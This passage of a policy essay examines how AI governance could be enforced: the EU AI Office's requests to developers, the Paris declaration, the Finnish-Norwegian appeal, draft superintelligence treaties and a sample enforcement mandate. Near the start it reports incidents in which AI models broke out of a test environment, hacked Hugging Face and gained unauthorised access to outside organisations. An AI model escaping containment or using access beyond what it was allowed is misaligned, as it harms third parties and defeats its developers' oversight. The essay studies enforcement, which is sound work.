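The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. He describes the Office as "very cooperative" until it sent the requests. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

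Two incidents have since tested these powers. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the Commission's response on 14 October. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

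Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a slightly different account on 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the first requests concerned outside testing and the monitoring of released models. She said the companies had answered, and that on 6 November the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Some reports in October had described these inquiries as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step.

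The companies' replies are weak evidence that the threat of a fine works. Answering a questionnaire requires little of a developer, so in Downs and colleagues' terms the obligation is shallow. A better test would be whether a developer delays a release or pays for safer test environments because the Commission asks it to.

The Commission may also struggle to detect breaches. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing. In July the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and the unit had struggled to get access to some of those models, including Anthropic's Mythos.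 Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the July incidents. Lawyers contest its reach (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One likely argument is that the duties apply only to models a company offers in the EU, and these agents escaped during the companies' own tests. If the courts accept that argument, the Commission will have little power over the period before release, when a developer may know least about what a new model can do.

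In the earlier deterrence model, the expected fine is 0.9 percent of turnover if there is a 60 percent chance that the Commission finds a breach and a 50 percent chance that it then imposes the maximum fine. If the chance of finding the breach is only 20 percent, the expected fine falls to 0.3 percent. A developer that expects a faster release to bring in more profit than that would risk the fine, unless it also feared losing the European market.

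### Could a developer withhold its models?

A developer can avoid most of these duties by not offering a model in the EU. Suppose its European sales bring in a yearly profit equal to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. It will stay only if complying costs less than that profit. The maximum fine equals eighteen months of that profit, so a single fine would not necessarily drive it out.

In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next image-and-text models out of the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. When it published them that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about data protection, because the Irish regulator had asked Meta to stop training on Europeans' posts, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The case shows that a large developer will give up some European users over a legal dispute, but it is little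 evidence of how one would respond to a safety order.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Those changes were easy to make. A developer asked to delay its best model for six months while its rivals carried on would have more reason to stay out of the country.

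Withholding a model also hurts European customers, which gives the Commission a reason to hold back. Hospitals and software firms that had built their systems on the model would press the Commission to settle. Keeping a model off the market doesn't protect Europeans from everything it might do either, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Paris.

The Commission has less control over open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. It could order the developer to withdraw such a model, but people who already had copies could keep running them. The Next Web gives the example of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

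### Promises without penalties

The UN's arrangements are the most inclusive and require the least of governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who publish a yearly report on the opportunities and risks of AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it planned to hold in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its mandate. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can demand records from a company or find a state in breach.

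The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law, though it would be breaking a public promise.

Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' published accounts, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would trigger a warning and what the warning would contain. Without an agreed trigger, it is hard to show that a government that stays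 silent about an accident has broken the agreement.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next summit, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay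 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The difference would matter if either side accused the other of a breach. A drone strike on one vehicle is a military decision but hardly a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance anyway, because a human who approves every target a computer suggests may not really be making the decisions.

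The United States can hurt China's AI industry. On 16 November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. These controls are not a response to a breach finding, and they give China little reason to keep the Shenzhen promise, because the United States has not offered to relax them if it does. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries.

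The Paris declaration of 9 November contains more detailed promises. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and his office published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Press reports gave slightly different lists.

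The developers promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to work towards common evaluation methods and to share information about serious incidents.

The declaration doesn't name anyone to decide whether a signatory has kept these promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the text for lacking enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

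The criticism is fair, but the declaration could still make some difference. Its signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and in the EU the Commission can enforce such standards with fines. Published test results would also make it easier to see which developers fall behind. For a company that sells mainly outside the EU, the main consequence of breaking the promise would be embarrassment.

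### The call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal for stronger control of frontier AI. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

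The appeal names no sanctions. It also does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what states would do once they met. If the institution could publish what its inspectors found, it might have the first of the powers that range from publicity to force. Researchers have drafted treaties with stronger powers, but no government has adopted one.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed along with leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign.

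The United States objects to global control of AI in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over it. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

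The objection has some force. Most UN members have no frontier developers, so they could vote for limits that would barely affect them but would heavily burden American companies. A state whose companies would bear the limits has little reason to join, however good the hearings and appeals are. But the UN panel cannot limit anyone, so the American vote against it suggests that the government wants to avoid even the first steps towards a global body. It has been more willing to deal directly with China, where it gets something in return for its concessions.

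China is more willing to support new institutions, especially those it founds. In July 2026, 29 countries joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai, though The Next Web found few specifics in its plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

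Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration seven weeks after the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. The declaration refers to the appeal but drops the proposed institution, and its signatories offer only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. Winning over three more large economies seems to have required a weaker text, although the need to get companies to sign may also have played a part.

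The governments that signed the appeal could still pressure developers in other countries. The EU controls access to a large market, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using this leverage against American companies would invite the kind of retaliation that followed the fine on X, and ASML depends on American parts.

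## Writing enforcement clauses for an international AI body

The Finnish-Norwegian appeal left open who would find a breach and what would happen then. Four proposals by researchers give at least partial answers. Two are complete draft treaties that would stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The other two would let development continue under supervision.

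The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require approval for runs above 10²². By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed limit. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's penalties are almost identical, but it gives the decisions to a larger council.

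*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining an inspection agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that failed to meet the agency's standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of any model trained above a set amount of compute. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

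A dash in the table marks a point that the proposal's own summary does not settle.

| | MIRI agreement | Earlier draft treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Conditional safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach | A council, at first only the United States and China | A council of 15 states | An inspection agency monitors compliance | AI safety institutes, through audits |
| By what vote | Consensus | Majority | — | — |
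| What follows | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions or "protective actions" | The same | No imports of advanced chips until the state complies | A pause in development |
| Whether one state may act alone | Yes, even with force | Yes, even with force | — | — |
| How a state leaves | With 12 months' notice, after removing or disabling its large chip clusters | The same | Outsiders lose access to advanced chips | — |

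### Who would find a breach

The MIRI agreement sets short deadlines. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. By comparison, the nuclear agency's Board took more than four months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding a breach in 2005, and 15 months after finding one in 2025.

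But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The same rule presumably applies to breach findings. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the information the body collects and requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve every monitored training run in person. Each country could therefore learn about the other's breach without a vote, but might be unable to get a formal finding or a joint penalty.

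*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a council with no veto. Five of its 15 seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council and ten to elected states, and each member has one vote. The United States has resisted this kind of control. The draft also doesn't specify whether a breach finding needs a majority of the whole council or only of the members present. At the minimum attendance of ten, a finding would need eight votes under the first rule and six under the second. The Treaty of Versailles avoided this problem by counting an abstention as a vote against.

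The safety institutes have a different weakness. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then decide whether to pause an American company, and the Chinese institute would decide whether to pause a Chinese one. Each government would be judging its own companies, much as Germany complained that its creditors were judging their own case, so rival governments would have little reason to trust the result.

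Audits are also a less certain trigger than a limit on compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make safety tests reliable and comprehensive. A model that cannot do the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A body with the power to pause development on such evidence will make some wrong findings. A compute limit is easier to apply, although it may stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

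### A right to act alone

Both draft treaties let any member take "protective actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many treaties leave such threats unspoken, but they include them because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Stating the right explicitly also lets them limit it. A state that acts must publish its reasons, keep to what is necessary and proportionate, seize no territory, and stop once the threat ends.

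Paragraph 18 of the Versailles annex left it unclear whether one government could act alone and whether it could send troops. Article XII, the protective-action clause, allows both, but it does not specify who judges the evidence. Under the annex, the Commission had to find a default before any government could respond, whereas a member acting under Article XII needs only "credible evidence", with no finding by anybody else. The member should try sanctions or the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that wanted to strike could describe almost any fast-moving AI project that way.

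Both drafts also presume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, which makes the right broader than it looks. A company that went slightly over the limits could therefore meet the first condition for an attack, though the attack would still have to be proportionate.

The council reviews each protective action afterwards. In the earlier draft, a majority could condemn an unjustified attack, even one by a permanent member of the Security Council. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could probably each veto a ruling against themselves. Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions. Germany made a similar promise about reprisals in 1919 and resisted the Ruhr occupation anyway. A state whose data centre has been bombed will say that the bombing was not measured, and countries outside the treaty will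 not have promised anything. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack.

Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with inspectors, which counts against the clause. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy some chips and end inspection of the rest.

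Scher and colleagues point out that leaving the clause out would not make a great power give up force. But including it would give states a legal justification for using force even when their claims of a breach were weak. A safer version would require an independent finding of a breach before any use of force, and would limit emergency action to reversible steps, such as switching off a cluster.

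### Deterrence without a body

Some strategists think states will restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. They want governments to make the threat more stable by, for example, spelling out how they would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

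Sabotage by a rival avoids the main weakness of collective sanctions, because a rival that fears falling behind has its own reason to act and doesn't need anyone's vote. Successful sabotage also removes the gain from the project, which a fine or an embargo does not.

However, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because a government would have to spot a dangerous AI project before it was finished, whereas nuclear powers threaten to respond to an attack that nobody could miss. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so a government might strike a harmless project or wait too long. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and a strike on the territory of a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

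The arrangement also gives the target no dependable way to end the threat, the same problem Iraq faced in the 1990s. If no body trusted by both sides can confirm that a project has stopped, a government that gives in to sabotage may face more of it.

Supporters can fairly reply that the same threat would lie behind any AI treaty, including MIRI's. But an international body could improve on the threat alone by setting a limit in advance, inspecting both sides and confirming compliance, all of which would make a mistaken attack less likely. Governments could start with those tasks even if they never agreed on joint penalties.

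### Larger gains and slower penalties

A government may expect to gain much more from breaking an AI treaty than from imposing an illegal tariff. If it believes that a prohibited model would give it a lasting military or economic lead, the gain from a breach (g in the earlier deterrence model) might be 300 instead of 30. With the other values unchanged, the sanction would have to be at least 1,000 to deter the breach. But the state would lose only 60 by leaving, so it would leave rather than accept the sanction. Even certain detection and punishment would not deter the breach, because the state would gain 300 from it and could still leave for a loss of 60.

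Making members lose more by leaving could also deter innocent ones from joining. With a 5 percent chance of a wrong finding, the sanction would have to be about 1,090, and an innocent member's expected loss would be 27. Membership is worth only 10 to it, so it would refuse to join unless the chance of a wrong finding were below 2 percent. That would be hard for a new body with immature tests to achieve.

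Sanctions may also work too slowly. League of Nations experts thought an oil embargo on Italy would need at least three months to take full effect. The most advanced AI models take months to train, so a state could finish training one before an embargo hurt it, and tightening the embargo afterwards would not remove the model.

Early detection helps more than severe sanctions. Suppose the body finds 60 percent of prohibited runs in time to stop them before they produce any benefit. The expected gain falls from 300 to 120, and a sanction of 400 is enough. If it finds 90 percent in time, the expected gain is 30 and the sanction need only be about 67. These figures assume that someone can stop the run, for example because inspectors are in the building and the operator obeys them, or because the chips cannot run without outside approval.

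Whether a state would gain from building superintelligence depends on what the superintelligence would do. Scher and colleagues believe it would endanger everyone, including the state that built it. A government that agreed would need little deterring unless it expected a rival to build superintelligence first. The penalties are for governments in that position and for those that disagree about the danger.

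AI companies carry out most of the work that such a treaty would restrict, so the treaty has to deter them as well as states. Governments can fine a company, revoke its licence or prosecute its managers, none of which an international body can easily do to a state. The MIRI agreement therefore requires every member to punish prohibited research under its own law. But a government that hopes to benefit from a company's breach may choose not to look for it. A mandate should penalise a government's failure to deal with a breach separately from the breach itself, and more heavily.

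### Detection as facilities shrink

Limits on training compute appeal to drafters because the largest data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues say that facilities with computing power equal to more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips are visible in satellite images and usually give off distinctive heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that smaller facilities are harder to detect.

Smaller facilities will also become more important. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. If this lowered the chance of detection in the deterrence model from 60 to 30 percent, the sanction would have to double to 2,000.

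The MIRI agreement would cover much more than giant data centres. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

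Each of these measures would improve detection but create other problems. A limit of 16 chips would cover many universities and ordinary companies, so the body would find more paperwork errors and need a lenient way to handle them. Restrictions on research would also be far more controversial than inspections of data centres. Belfield would track only the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, through a registry backed by random audits. A registry is much easier to accept, but it would not cover training methods that no longer need such chips.

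### Chips as a penalty

Withholding chips meets most of the conditions for an effective embargo. Frontier developers need them, and only a few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each type of equipment controlled by the main nuclear export group has 6 to 59. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Advanced chips are also harder to stockpile than oil, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

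Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members could let a state buy chips again once it complied. This makes a ban on chip sales more suitable than bombing or confiscation when a finding might be wrong.

An import ban on chips has three limits. It leaves the offender with the chips it already has, which may be enough for the prohibited training run. It hurts a country less if that country can make its own chips. It also cannot deter a state that the suppliers have already cut off. China already faces American chip restrictions, so it would have less to lose from a finding of breach. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies, without China, but he notes that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back. For China, the promise of chips in return for verified compliance would probably matter more than the threat of another ban.

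Exporters would also lose sales. A chip ban would protect AI developers in member states from foreign rivals, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did for companies in its member states, but chip manufacturers would bear the cost. Belfield argues that governments would still take part, because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven" to undercut their own companies. That is plausible when the offender is small, but exporters would probably want compensation for cutting off one of the industry's largest customers.

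Scholefield and colleagues describe a related idea by Robert Trager and others, in which a new organisation would certify that countries meet AI safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would spread the cost over more industries and protect companies that had paid to comply, though it would also raise prices for their customers.

### Leaving an AI agreement

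The MIRI agreement allows a state to leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The state must give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country or disable them. It could still face protective action after it leaves. These conditions are severe, but a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the chips it needed. The United States or China would also keep its veto during the notice period.

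Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep members bound by the limit while the outsider caught up.

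This reasoning assumes, as Finke states, that the members have no reliable way to prevent or predict the outsider's progress and that construction does not get faster. Monitoring chip sales would weaken the first assumption and allow longer notice. If construction got faster, even four months' notice would be too long.

A four-month notice period also helps a member that wants to race. The MIRI agreement gives states 120 days just to list their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities at home. Moving them abroad under inspection would surely take longer. A better answer to Finke's scenario is an escape clause that lets the members jointly raise the limit within four months if an outsider is catching up. A member worried about the outsider would then have less reason to leave, and the longer notice period could still apply to a member that simply wanted to avoid the rules.

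Governments will also want to know when the limits themselves will end. Under the MIRI agreement, both the United States and China would have to agree to relax them, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. Finke instead recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. A country may be more willing to wait if it can see how the limits might end.

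Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to discourage exit. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, use chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, or put important data centres in third countries. The last option resembles the Iranian security account, since others would hold something valuable before any dispute began. All three would make penalties faster and more certain, but they would also let a rival disable computing that hospitals or armies rely on in a dispute unrelated to the treaty. Governments would therefore need great confidence in the rules on when anyone could use them.

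### An illustrative mandate

The draft below applies the historical results to an AI body. It illustrates how the five choices fit together and adds a sixth clause on exit. Its numbers are rough guesses. In the voting rules, "members" excludes the accused state.

| Choice | Clause | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach | Seven independent experts decide by majority within 14 days. None may come from the accused or accusing state. Refusing access for more than 24 hours is itself a breach. Either side may appeal to three arbitrators, who rule within another 14 days. An outside authority fills vacancies if members cannot agree. | The United States and China, which would have no veto |
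| Deciding the response | A late report brings a published notice and 14 days to correct it. A state that hides or tolerates a prohibited run must pause it at once. It loses its deposit and faces a chip ban ten days after the final ruling, unless two-thirds of members vote against these penalties. | Governments that want to protect an ally case by case |
| Limiting the penalties | The body may use only notices, fixed fines on firms, pauses, deposits and chip bans. Wider trade sanctions need a two-thirds vote. The mandate authorises no force and no single-member action. | Supporters of the MIRI agreement, who want the threat of force |
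| Applying them | Members stop chip exports to the offender within seven days. A common fund covers part of the exporters' losses. National authorities collect fines from firms. | Chipmakers, and governments that would pay into the fund |
| Ending them | Each ruling lists the steps required. Penalties end ten days after inspectors confirm them, as do members' own sanctions for the same breach, unless two-thirds vote to continue. | Governments that want to keep sanctions for other purposes |
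| Leaving | A state gives 12 months' notice. Inspections and open cases continue, and the body keeps the deposit for two more years. Members may jointly raise the training limit within four months if an outsider is catching up. | Governments that want a quick exit, and campaigners who oppose any higher limit |

Suppose a company reports a permitted training run nine days after starting it, because its lawyers misread the rules. The body publishes a notice, the company files the missing documents within two weeks, and the case ends. Chayes and Chayes would approve of the notice, since most failures of this kind need only a reminder. If the company is late again, its government fines it a fixed amount. The state faces no penalty unless it refuses to enforce the rule.

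A state's undeclared training run is a harder test. Suppose a whistleblower reports one and the state refuses to let inspectors in. After 24 hours the refusal counts as a breach, so the experts do not have to prove what is happening inside. If the state appeals, the chip ban would take full effect about 45 days after inspectors request access. That is fast by the standards of the League or the nuclear agency, and the ban may take effect before the run ends.

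The order to pause would still depend on the state's cooperation, because nobody could enforce it from outside. A small country that imports its chips might well comply. The United States or China could ignore the order, lose its deposit and finish the run on chips it already had. For these two states, the body would mainly be useful for giving the other side an early and credible warning, and for offering a route back to compliance that did not require either to trust the other's word. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would say that the rival's reaction was the real deterrent, and in this case they would probably be right.

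Finally, suppose a state gives notice of withdrawal two days after inspectors ask to visit a site. Under this mandate, the notice has no effect for a year, so the state must still open the site, the experts can still rule, and the deposit stays where it is. If the state expels the inspectors, as North Korea did, it commits a further breach and loses its chip imports while still a member. If it is leaving because an outsider is about to overtake it, the members can raise the limit and ask it to stay. But a government that believes it is months away from a decisive lead may accept all these consequences, and the other members would then have to decide what to do without help from the mandate.
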